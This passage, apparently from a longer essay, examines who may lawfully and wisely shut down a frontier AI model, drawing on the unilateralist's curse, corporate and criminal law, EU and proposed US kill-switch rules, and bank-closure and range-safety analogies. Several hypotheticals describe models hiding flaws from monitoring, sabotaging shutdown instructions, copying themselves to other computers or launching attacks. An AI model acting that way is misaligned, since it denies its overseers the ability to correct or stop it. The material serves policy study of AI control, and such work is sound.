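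Even this limited authority is doubtful. Raz's test is whether people are likely to do better by following someone, so being right once is not enough. The engineers would need a record of sound warnings, and hardly anyone has a record of shutting down frontier models. The hospital would also struggle to distinguish them from engineers acting out of a grudge.

The two accounts can also disagree in the other direction. If the company's board voted to stop the model to ruin a competitor that relied on it, the board might follow every rule and the customers' contracts might allow the shutdown. The hospital would still have no reason of its own to cooperate with the shutdown.

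Both accounts mainly concern what other people owe the group. Simmons's distinction suggests that the engineers could be justified in stopping the model without having the right to forbid a cloud host from restarting it. They would have to persuade the host, which may be easier than it sounds, because a host that believed the warning would have its own moral reasons not to run the model, regardless of who gave the warning.

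### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone with access is competent and well-meaning, letting any one of them act alone tends to produce too many shutdowns. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that when several people can each do something alone, the most enthusiastic of them decides whether it happens. For example, in 1859 many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, did so, thinking that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of land.

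Suppose that ten people can each shut down a safe model, and that each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it should be shut down. The chance that nobody makes this mistake is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 40%. In general, if N people can act and each independently errs with probability p, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

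Requiring several people to agree reduces this risk, but they may then fail to stop a dangerous model. In the table, each person is assumed to have a 30% chance of noticing a real danger. The last column gives the average loss if the danger is real in one case out of a hundred, counting a wrongful shutdown as a loss of 1 and a missed danger as a loss of 100.

| People who must agree | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance of a needed shutdown | Average loss |
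|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 97% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 9% | 85% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1% | 62% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 35% | 0.65 |

With these numbers, requiring two people is best. If the harm from a missed danger were only 10, requiring three would be better, and if it were 1,000, any one person should be free to act. Someone who thinks human extinction is at stake will therefore nearly always conclude that one person is enough. But the most alarmed person is the most likely to have overestimated the stakes, so it would be safer for others to choose the rule before anyone is alarmed.

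The benefit of requiring a second or third person to agree also depends on whether they think independently. If all ten people rely on the same log and always reach the same conclusion, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 5% and the chance of a needed one is 30%, however many have to agree.

People who cannot consult the others can still correct for the curse. Bostrom and colleagues advise them to imagine that they are the only one in favour, and ask whether the action still looks worthwhile. In their example, each person estimates an action's value with a typical error of 1. If only one person is able to act, that person should go ahead if the estimate is above 0. If four people are able to act, each should go ahead only if their own estimate is above 1. Those who find this too hard can follow existing rules, hold a vote or guess how a vote would go.

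It is not obvious who should vote. If only the people with access do, two engineers out of three could overrule millions of users. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought an action was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to do it, so counting only those who can act may favour action. In a shutdown, counting only those people could instead favour inaction, because people who think frontier models are too dangerous to build often refuse to work on them and so have no access.

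The unilateralist's curse applies to releasing a model as well as to shutting one down. If several companies can each release a dangerous capability, the most optimistic company decides for everyone. A shutdown may then correct an earlier release that was itself a result of the curse.

The most worried group can start a shutdown alone. But if a complete shutdown requires every cloud host to cooperate, the least worried host can block it. People acting on their own judgement may therefore start too many shutdowns and complete too few.

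### Do people act alone too rarely?

Some critics think the warning about the curse does more harm than the curse itself. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists people who did a great deal of good by acting alone, such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. The post argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the urge to conform already discourage people from acting alone, and that a rule of deferring to the group would discourage them further.

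Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most of the people who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong. They reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. They also concede that where people are already too reluctant to act alone, following their advice would make them more reluctant.

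This concession matters for shutdowns because much of the evidence suggests that people hesitate too long. NASA's managers launched Challenger despite explicit warnings, and regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. Suppose each of the ten people had only a one-in-three chance of daring to act on what they believed. If one person is enough, the chance of a needed shutdown falls from 97% to 65%, and the chance of a wrongful one falls from 40% to about 15%. If three have to agree, the chance of a needed shutdown is only 7%. Requiring agreement protects hospitals from overconfident engineers, but it could prevent most needed shutdowns if the engineers are timid.

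Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks that society often deals with the curse already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests exist to catch the problem. An engineer who pauses a model for half an hour while colleagues check the alarm is in a similar position. Armstrong argues that the curse matters most where a new technology, such as future AI, carries a small risk of enormous harm and regulation is weak. With so little experience of the technology, people's estimates of the danger will differ widely, so the most extreme estimate will be further from the truth.

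One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that people should think for themselves but act together. This is good advice for people who have time to win support, but it is less help to the three engineers, who have tried to persuade the chief executive and failed.

### Does it matter if others can undo the shutdown?

A group needs less evidence to justify an action that others can undo. In the earlier example of a million users who each lose $100 a day, a week's suspension costs $700 million. If the group deleted every copy of the weights and the company took 200 days to train a replacement, the users would lose $20 billion. If the danger would do $1 trillion of harm, a suspension that averted it would be worth its cost if the harm had more than a 0.07% chance of happening. For deletion, the chance would have to be above 2%, even without counting the cost of training the replacement.

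This comparison assumes that a week is long enough for others to find out whether the danger is real, and that they will keep the model off if it is. If the chief executive would restart it on Monday, the suspension protects people only until then. Deletion would last longer and would also prevent a thief from copying the weights later. These advantages matter when someone is about to steal the weights or use the model to seize power.

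The group would need much stronger evidence to delete the model than to suspend it, because nobody else could reverse a mistaken deletion. After a suspension, the directors, a regulator or the courts can examine the logs and decide what should happen. Deletion would also destroy the best evidence of whether the model was dangerous, which investigators might need to recognise the same fault in another model. A group that chose deletion should be able to explain why a suspension would not have worked.

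Even a temporary shutdown can cause irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient whose hospital had no fallback. Leaving the model on can also cause irreversible harm, for example if it copies itself to other computers while the directors are discussing the logs. Anyone who claims that a temporary shutdown or another day's wait is harmless has to consider what would happen in the meantime. Bostrom and colleagues add that reversible actions can lead to a damaging tug-of-war. The engineers might stop the model, their managers restart it and the engineers stop it again, which could be worse for a hospital than if the model had simply stayed on or off.

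A suspension is easier to justify if the group hands the decision to someone else by a fixed time. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined the DNA of different organisms until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Engineers who stopped a model alone would not have the advantage of such an agreement beforehand. They could still give the logs to the directors and a regulator the same night and let them decide whether to extend the suspension. If the engineers renewed it themselves every week, they would need the same justification as for a permanent shutdown.

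## Who has the legal power to order an AI system off?

The three engineers with the worrying logs had access to their company's model but no authority to stop it. The company's directors and executives have the clearest legal authority to do so. European Union officials can have a model withdrawn from the European market, while American officials must rely on powers that Congress created for other purposes. Several bills would change that, but none had become law by late November 2026.

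### What a company's leaders and hosts may do

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware law puts a company's board in charge of its business. A majority of directors at a properly called meeting can therefore order a shutdown, although a single director can't. A chief executive has the powers that the board and the bylaws grant, which normally include withdrawing a product.

Shareholders might sue over the lost revenue, but Delaware's judges rarely overrule directors who acted honestly, had no personal stake in the decision and informed themselves first. The last condition is the hardest to meet in an emergency. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable for agreeing to sell the company after a two-hour meeting at which they had barely examined the terms. Delaware has since let companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so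 a hurried vote to stop a model would now carry less financial risk for them.

Directors can also be sued for ignoring a danger. Boeing's shareholders sued its board over the 737 MAX, claiming the board had no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021, and the two sides settled for $237.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors have to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects. That gives them more freedom to give up revenue for safety, but they also have to consider people a shutdown could harm, such as patients in hospitals that use the model.

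A cloud host's right to shut off an AI system depends on its contract with the developer, which is usually private. Standard cloud terms let a host suspend a customer whose use threatens security or breaks the law. A convincing warning from a few engineers might not meet that condition, and the developer could sue a host that acted on it. The host would be much safer acting on a government order, because American contract law generally excuses a company that breaks a promise when such an order forbids it to perform.

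### What an employee risks

An engineer who stops a model without permission will probably lose her job, and she could go to prison. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to send a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Under the act, damage includes making a system unavailable, and a serious first offence carries up to ten years in prison.

Engineers who are authorised to use a computer system can still break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by damaging it. The Supreme Court decided in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, that people who are entitled to open a file do not break the act's rules on access by opening it for a bad reason. But causing damage is a separate offence. Michael Thomas, who looked after the computers of a Texas software company, deleted backups and disabled alerts before he resigned in 2011. He argued that deleting files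 was part of his job. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017 because his employer had never authorised him to harm its systems. Unlike Thomas, the engineers would be trying to prevent trouble, but the offence depends on whether they meant to cause the damage, whatever their reason.

The engineers could plead necessity, arguing that they broke the law to prevent something worse. American courts rarely accept this defense and usually require that the harm was imminent and that the defendant had no reasonable legal alternative. A prosecutor would ask why the engineers had not called the directors or a regulator first.

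The law protects employees who report a danger much better than employees who shut a system down themselves. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it, but it does not protect an engineer who stops the model herself.

### What officials can already do

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known stop requirement. Under Article 14, developers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must design each system so that the people overseeing it can halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. An employer could use this to stop only its own use of the software. Article 26 requires an organisation to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. EU lawmakers have postponed both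 duties, so neither applies yet.

Article 79 of the EU AI Act lets national regulators order a risky system off the market, but they have to evaluate it first and can give its developer up to 15 working days to comply. The procedure would therefore be of little use in an emergency. Perez complains that the act leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when the system may resume, which is a little harsh given the power in Article 79.

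The European Commission has more direct power over general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 93 lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, for example if an evaluation raises serious concern about a risk to the whole EU. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. The Commission's power covers only the European market, so the model could keep running everywhere else.

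A South Korean law on digital services provides for an "emergency shutdown" to prevent urgent harm to people's lives or bodies. According to Perez, the shutdown happens only if a government agency requests it. Engineers or directors who feared a disaster would therefore have to convince an agency to request one.

The United States has no comparable law, and its government used an export control directive to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. Perez notes that the Commerce Department never published the directive or stated its legal basis. In an executive order on AI signed a week earlier, President Trump had expressly declined to authorise compulsory licensing of new models. The government's evidence was a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic objected that the flaw was narrow and already known, and that officials had disclosed no specific national security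 finding. The company wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic would have struggled to challenge the directive in court. The main American law on exports, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies. If the department relied on that law, Anthropic could still have argued that the directive violated the Constitution, but a judge could not simply have asked whether the evidence justified it.

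An export control is also an unreliable way to shut a system down, because it only restricts access by foreigners. Anthropic had not checked its users' nationality, but a developer that had could have obeyed the same directive and kept its model running for Americans.

Sometimes officials don't need legal power to get a company to comply. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in the summer of 2026 because the government asked it to. The company complied under protest, although the request rested on voluntary agreements. Its executives were probably worried about what officials would do if they refused.

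Courts can also stop a system. An American judge can issue a temporary order within days, sometimes hours, if the person asking would probably win the case and would suffer irreparable harm without the order. The order also binds people who know about it and work closely with the company, and these could include its cloud hosts. The engineers would need somebody with a legal claim, such as a state attorney general, to bring the case, and would have to show a judge the logs.

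### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would give American officials a power designed for AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, after which the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

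The sponsors' draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. Its rules bind companies that sell access to such a system over a network and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down its system after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Homeland Security Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Other kinds require no injury, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The order would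 have to be proportionate to the incident.

The engineers' case might qualify if their logs showed that the model had hidden the software flaws from the company's monitoring. The Fable jailbreak fits less well, because the worry was that people could trick the model into giving dangerous help, not that it was acting against its developer's wishes. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and the break-in began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

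The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials would have no direct way to shut the system down and no access to the company's servers. The company would also have to preserve the weights, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials could inspect its sites to check.

A company could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The draft gives customers no similar right, and it sets no conditions for switching the system back on.

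A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That would be severe for a company earning $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company earning $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, could pay the fine and keep the model running. The Attorney General could then seek a court order requiring compliance, which would be much harder to ignore.

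Cloud hosts might need separate orders. A host that earned $400 million a year from selling access to the model would fall below the bill's threshold and could legally keep serving the model unless the Secretary changed the definition by rule, as the bill allows.

### The other proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to developers. The bill would require anyone who sells an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, which the company, not the government, would activate, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On that description, the company would judge the evidence, and a court would have no official order to review. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but Rand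 Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would let officials act before an incident occurs. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials would have to predict a catastrophe, and experts could easily disagree about whether one was imminent.

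Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban might have to surrender their technology to the government for destruction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. By contrast, an order under the Kill Switch Act would leave the weights intact.

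California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that also falls well short of creating a power to shut AI systems down. He told officials and outside experts to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, but the order did not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. One idea on their list was a switch that an independent organisation would keep checking for reliability, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Those checks would show whether the switch worked, but the experts would still have to propose who could use it, on what evidence, and who could review the decision. Newsom admitted that the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive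 Order to hasten AI safeguards*. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly.

In Britain, the government rejected an amendment on the subject from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer.

### The opponents' reasons

Paul told the Senate that an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that check prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses Paul's concern, because few makers of medical software would meet its thresholds. But a prescription tool that ran on a covered model would still stop when the model did. Under the bill, officials must consider the risk of disrupting critical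 infrastructure, and they could require developers to be able to move such services to a backup.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objects that the debate misunderstands the technology. He told NBC News that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). He would rather require monitoring. Gates is right that developers can already turn off their hosted models, and monitoring would help people notice when they should. But it would not settle who may give the order, which was the main dispute in June, since Anthropic could cut off access from the start.

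President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Before November's elections, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost Congress, and Democrats then won both houses. Unless he changes his mind, supporters of a shutdown law would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

Officials could also abuse such a power. A federal judge had already stopped the Department of Defense from enforcing measures that appeared designed to punish Anthropic, and shutting down a company's main product would be a far more effective punishment. The Kill Switch Act limits this danger by defining the incidents it covers and allowing a court to review each order, but a company could lose many of its customers before the court ruled.

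### How much law is there?

Perez argues that a law on stopping AI must specify four things: what people can physically interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. He used these criteria to assess forty laws, treaties, policies and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding duties to stop a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could resume. None of the leading developers' own safety frameworks provided for halting a model that was already running.

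Counting instruments is a crude way to measure the law, because a major statute counts the same as a company's policy. Some of the forty were private documents that could not impose legal duties on anyone. Even the seven binding instruments were incomplete, which is more informative than the count.

Perez's other evidence is his survey of incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. He found that nothing had stopped the system in about 80% of the cases he kept. Two language models from rival laboratories separately judged whether anything had stopped the system in each case, who had stopped it and, if nothing had, whether anybody could have. Perez fixed their instructions in advance so that he could not adjust them to suit the results.

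The 80% probably overstates how often people fail to stop AI in general. If an engineer turns off a faulty system before it hurts anyone, there may be no incident to report. The two language models also learned from much of the same text and could make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove they were right. It was especially hard for them to judge whether somebody could have stopped a system, because a news report may not mention who had access.

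Perez also found that stops were more common when systems were more autonomous. This may be because people notice a robot that has injured someone sooner than they notice a biased risk score, and not because more autonomous systems are easier to stop.

He concludes that existing institutions are best at stopping systems once the harm is visible. The grounding of the 737 MAX supports this better than his incident data do, which contain no catastrophe caused by a frontier model. Among other reforms, he wants officials to have emergency power over the infrastructure that AI runs on. They could then directly order each cloud host to stop, even if the developer refused to cooperate.

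### What an order adds for a small group

An order would matter most to the hosts. In the earlier example, an institution that stood to gain 1 or lose 3 had to be more than 75% sure of success before it joined. A host's loss would come mainly from the developer's claims against it. If a legal order protected the host from most of those claims and cut its loss to 0.5, the threshold would fall to 33% (0.5/1.5). If the host would be fined 1 for refusing, whatever happened, it should comply even if it expected a reversal, because losing 0.5 is better than losing 1.

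An order would also protect the engineers who carried it out. Stopping the model would become part of their job, and if the chief executive told them to restart it, they would have a good legal reason to refuse.

But the group has to obtain the order first. If three engineers could not persuade their chief executive, they would have to persuade a minister, a regulator or a judge, who would probably ask for the chief executive's account too. Directors have an easier task because they can lawfully order their own company to shut the system down, though they may still need the hosts to cooperate.

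Even a lawful order can meet resistance. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The US Interior Department then halted deepwater drilling for six months. Companies that served the rigs sued, and in June a federal judge blocked the halt because the department had not shown why one accident made all the other rigs dangerous. The department's report had also given the false impression that outside engineers supported the halt. The department issued a new order with fuller reasons in July and lifted it in October, several weeks early.

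The department clearly had authority over drilling, and everyone could see the harm, yet the companies that were losing money still fought the order. A developer or its customers would have the same reason to challenge an AI shutdown. A judge would want to know why the evidence justified stopping the whole system, and a few hours of logs might not be enough to show that.

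## What would make a shutdown by a few people hold?

People resist a shutdown when they lose something they need or distrust whoever ordered it. Developers and lawmakers can reduce both problems beforehand by arranging substitutes and by agreeing who may stop a system, on what evidence and for how long. A few people could then act within hours without consulting every hospital and bank that uses the model. They would still have some support, because the institutions that depend on the model would already have accepted the rules. Officials who close failing banks have worked under rules like these for decades.

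### How officials close a bank

American banks pay premiums to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government body that insures each customer's deposits at a bank up to $250,000. When a bank fails, a regulator closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver, which gives the FDIC control of the bank's property and contracts. The FDIC usually has weeks to prepare, and it quietly invites other banks to bid. Its staff arrive on a Friday evening, and the branches reopen under the buyer's name, often on Monday. Insured customers lose nothing, so they have little reason to campaign for the old management.

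The FDIC had about a day to prepare for the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups. The bank had roughly $209 billion in assets and $175 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, according to the official figures in Calculated Risk's *Bank Failure #1 in 2023* (2023). On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day. S&P Global (2023) reported that California's regulator took over the bank on Friday because it was insolvent and short of cash.

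The first plan fully protected only insured deposits. The FDIC (2023) moved them to a new bank and promised customers access by Monday morning. Anyone with more than $250,000 would get part of the excess within a week and might wait much longer for the remainder. About nine-tenths of the money was above the limit, and many start-ups needed it to pay their staff.

Officials abandoned that plan within two days. On Sunday the Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, approved an exception for risks to the whole financial system, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. New York's regulator closed another bank, Signature, the same day. On Monday the FDIC moved all the deposits and nearly all the assets to a temporary "bridge bank" that it ran itself, and customers could use their cards and cheques as before. Shareholders and some creditors got no protection, and the senior managers lost their jobs,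 according to the official statement quoted by National Law Review. Two weeks later First Citizens Bank took over all the deposits and loans, and the 17 branches opened under its name on 27 March, the FDIC (2023) announced. The FDIC initially estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion.

Officials could move this fast because Congress had long since passed the law they needed. The OCC, which regulates national banks, cited an existing statute when it approved the first replacement bank, and it let the FDIC open that bank as soon as the approval letter arrived. The FDIC also had a practised procedure and an insurance fund. The bridge bank inherited the old bank's contracts, so the suppliers had a legal duty to keep working for it, as the FDIC (2023) reminded them.

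The bank's closure held because officials gave its customers what they needed. The weak point of the first plan was the insurance limit, which left most of the money out of reach and risked a panic at other banks. Officials had to promise far more than the law normally allowed, but they never gave the bank back to its owners.

Shutting down an AI model would be harder than closing a bank in two ways. First, a replacement model may do the work less well, while a dollar is worth as much in a bridge bank as it was in the old one. Second, the FDIC could keep much of the failed bank running under a new chief executive, but new management would make an AI model safe only if the danger came from the managers, for example if they were using a sound model to seize power. In most other cases, customers would need a different system.

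### The officer who can destroy a rocket

Second Thoughts takes as its model the range safety officer, who follows rules set in advance. Before a launch, engineers calculate how far the rocket can stray before its debris could hit people on the ground. If the rocket crosses that limit, the officer sends a coded radio signal that blows it up or cuts its engines. The officer does not ask the company that built the rocket or the customer whose satellite is on board, because both accepted this risk when they agreed to launch. When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, its two boosters flew on until the range safety officer destroyed them.

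On many launches, a computer on the rocket now decides whether to destroy it, but the destruct system still has to work. During the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up after the destruct system fired. SpaceX had to fix this before Starship could fly again.

A range safety officer, who can destroy a rocket that strays off course, has an easier job than someone watching an AI model. The rocket's limits are drawn on a map, and nobody on the ground needs the rocket to keep flying. Engineers who find suspicious logs have no such clear limit to apply, and hospitals may need their model the whole time. The officer's independence is easier to copy than these conditions. Someone who neither owns shares in the developer nor reports to its chief executive is less likely to delay a shutdown for one more test.

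### What to arrange before a model has to stop

Each arrangement below helps a shutdown meet at least one of the three tests: turning the model off everywhere, keeping it off and protecting its users.

| Arrangement | Main cost | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker, safer model on standby | Reserved chips and regular testing | Protecting users |
| Several suppliers | Duplicate contracts and software | Protecting users |
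| Manual procedures | Staff who keep practising the work | Protecting users |
| Triggers fixed in advance | Some false alarms | Turning the model off in time |
| Rehearsals | Planned interruptions | Turning it off everywhere and protecting users |
| Staged stops | Exceptions that attackers could exploit | Protecting users |
| Conditions for restarting | A longer outage if the danger was minor | Keeping it off |

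Under a proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require AI providers to prepare a replacement for each important use, much as hospitals must have backup power. Suppose a company uses a frontier model to watch its network for intruders, and the developer learns that copies of the model are planning an attack. The developer would immediately send the company's requests to an older, weaker model, using instructions the developer had already adapted and tested, and the company would call in human specialists to help.

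*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for withdrawing dangerous models, recommends that developers write such fallbacks into their contracts. It also recommends that they keep a list of customers whose work affects people's safety, so that staff can call those customers first.

A second supplier helps a shutdown hold only if it has spare capacity. Suppose three developers each serve a third of demand and each uses 80% of its chips. If one stops, the other two have enough spare chips for only half its work. To take on all of it, they would have to leave a third of their chips idle in normal times. But if hospitals and other critical users account for a tenth of the lost work, the spare chips can easily serve them, provided they get priority.

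A hospital working by hand during an AI outage needs to provide only part of its usual service. Perez wants the law to require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an outage, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. Existing American rules on emergencies and data recovery do not require these institutions to be able to work without AI. Maintaining a minimum is much cheaper than maintaining a full replacement, but staff still have to practise the manual procedures.

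O'Brien and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which evidence should lead to which response. For example, if somebody used a model to design a new pathogen, the developer would call an emergency meeting, limit the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to an older one.

In one invented scenario, a model starts giving strange answers at one in the morning, and an automatic limit cuts off all but the essential customers. By five, the security staff have concluded that someone is hacking the service, but they don't know who. The chief executive is asleep. The head of the security team consults the company's written plan, shuts the model down without further permission, and alerts the government and the firms that supply the computers. The staff later discover that the attack came from the model.

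The three engineers with the worrying logs could have done the same thing on similar evidence if their company had authorized them beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to Toyota's factories, where any production worker can pull a cord to pause the line.

Rehearsing a shutdown can reveal a forgotten copy of the model or a hospital whose manual procedure no longer works. In the earlier example of a million users who each lose $100 a day, four one-hour rehearsals a year would cost about $17 million (1,000,000 × $100 × 4/24). A 30-day shutdown would cost $3 billion. If the chance of one is 2% a year, the expected cost is $60 million a year, and the rehearsals would pay for themselves if they cut that expected cost by about 28%. They would also be valuable if they made a necessary shutdown more likely to work.

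**Staged stops.** A developer can often limit a model before shutting it down, for example by blocking certain users, capping requests or taking away its access to other software. This gives critical customers time to switch. But every exception leaves part of the system running. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company decides against keeping a model available to a few approved customers because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

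The order of the steps also matters because, as Perez points out, cutting the power may destroy records that investigators need. He also suggests building in a delay before certain actions become final, such as holding a bank transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. Someone who stops the model in time could then also stop actions it had already ordered.

Perez wants officials to give reasons for each emergency shutdown order, state what must happen before the system can resume, and say who will check it. The order would expire after a short time unless officials showed again that it was necessary. The expiry date protects developers from officials who want to keep a model off for no good reason, but it also lets a developer wait out the order without fixing anything. A better rule might let the order expire only after somebody outside the company has tested the model.

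Contracts need a similar change. Many guarantee that a service will be available a certain percentage of the time. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an exception for emergencies, so that developers are not under pressure to bring back a dangerous model.

Perez also discusses proposals for chips that would work only while a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing its permission. Such chips would help a shutdown last, because people who wanted the model back would need permission as well as a host. The technology is still immature, and whoever granted permission would have enormous power over everyone who used the chips.

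### False alarms and stolen switches

A shutdown that is easy to start will sometimes start for no good reason. Suppose an emergency occurs on one day in a thousand, and an alarm detects 99% of emergencies but also goes off on 1% of ordinary days. Only about 9% of its alarms will be real. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who hear many false alarms begin to ignore all alarms.

They recommend matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A single alarm might justify only slowing the model down or filtering its answers, while a shutdown would require much more evidence. In the example, 9% of alarms are real emergencies, but among alarms confirmed by a second, equally accurate and independent check, the share would rise to about 91%. The second check takes time, so the milder response has to limit the damage until the check is finished. A good fallback also makes a false alarm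 less harmful, and staff who know this will be less afraid to act.

Attackers might also send fake shutdown orders, which could disrupt thousands of companies at once or force them onto a weaker model that is worse at spotting intruders. Perez therefore proposes that each host verify who sent an order and whether that person is authorized to give it, using equipment that the AI system cannot reach.

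Developers could also make starting a model harder than stopping it. If any one of ten people can stop it but restarting it takes three of them and an outside tester, someone who steals one person's credentials can cause an outage but cannot bring back a dangerous model. This is a sensible compromise for a model with a good fallback. If the model controls medical equipment, even a short false shutdown could kill someone, so the power to stop it would need stronger protection too.

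### Fallbacks with the same fault

An older model may be dangerous in the same way as the new one, since developers often build a series of models with similar methods and data. In the scenario with the hacking model, the company refuses to bring back any earlier version until it has tested them all for the same behaviour, so its customers have no AI fallback during the tests. The best argument for keeping manual procedures, even where a second model would be cheaper and better, is that they don't rely on a model that may have the same fault.

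Some systems should perhaps not rely on AI, so that they need no fallback when it is shut down. Second Thoughts proposes keeping any AI that might have to be shut down out of critical systems. O'Brien and colleagues similarly think that limiting AI's role in decisions such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon may be safer than planning for its failure. Keeping AI out of critical systems would make shutdowns easier, but banks and hospitals are already adopting frontier models and would have to give up the benefits. A ban is more realistic for the few uses where even a short interruption would be catastrophic.

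### Who would pay for spare capacity?

Companies may not buy enough protection on their own. Suppose a clinic would lose $500,000 in a long shutdown without a fallback and $100,000 with one. If it thinks there is a 2% chance of such a shutdown each year, the fallback saves it an average of $8,000 a year (0.02 × $400,000), so it would not pay $20,000 a year for one. But if the fallback would also save its patients $1 million in a shutdown, the total saving is $28,000 a year, and the fallback is worth the $20,000. A regulator could require the clinic to have one, or the government could pay part of the cost.

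Developers also have a reason to hesitate before withdrawing a model, because they may lose customers to rivals whose models have the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool some of these losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. Each developer would pay into a fund that covered part of the losses of any member that had to withdraw a model. The fund would need strict rules, since a developer whose model was failing commercially might otherwise invent a safety problem to collect a payout.

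Such a fund would resemble the FDIC's, but it could also cover too little. Silicon Valley Bank's customers had most of their money above the insurance limit. If a fund covered only a small part of the losses from a shutdown, people with uncovered losses would have a strong reason to oppose the shutdown.

### Does waiting make a shutdown harder?

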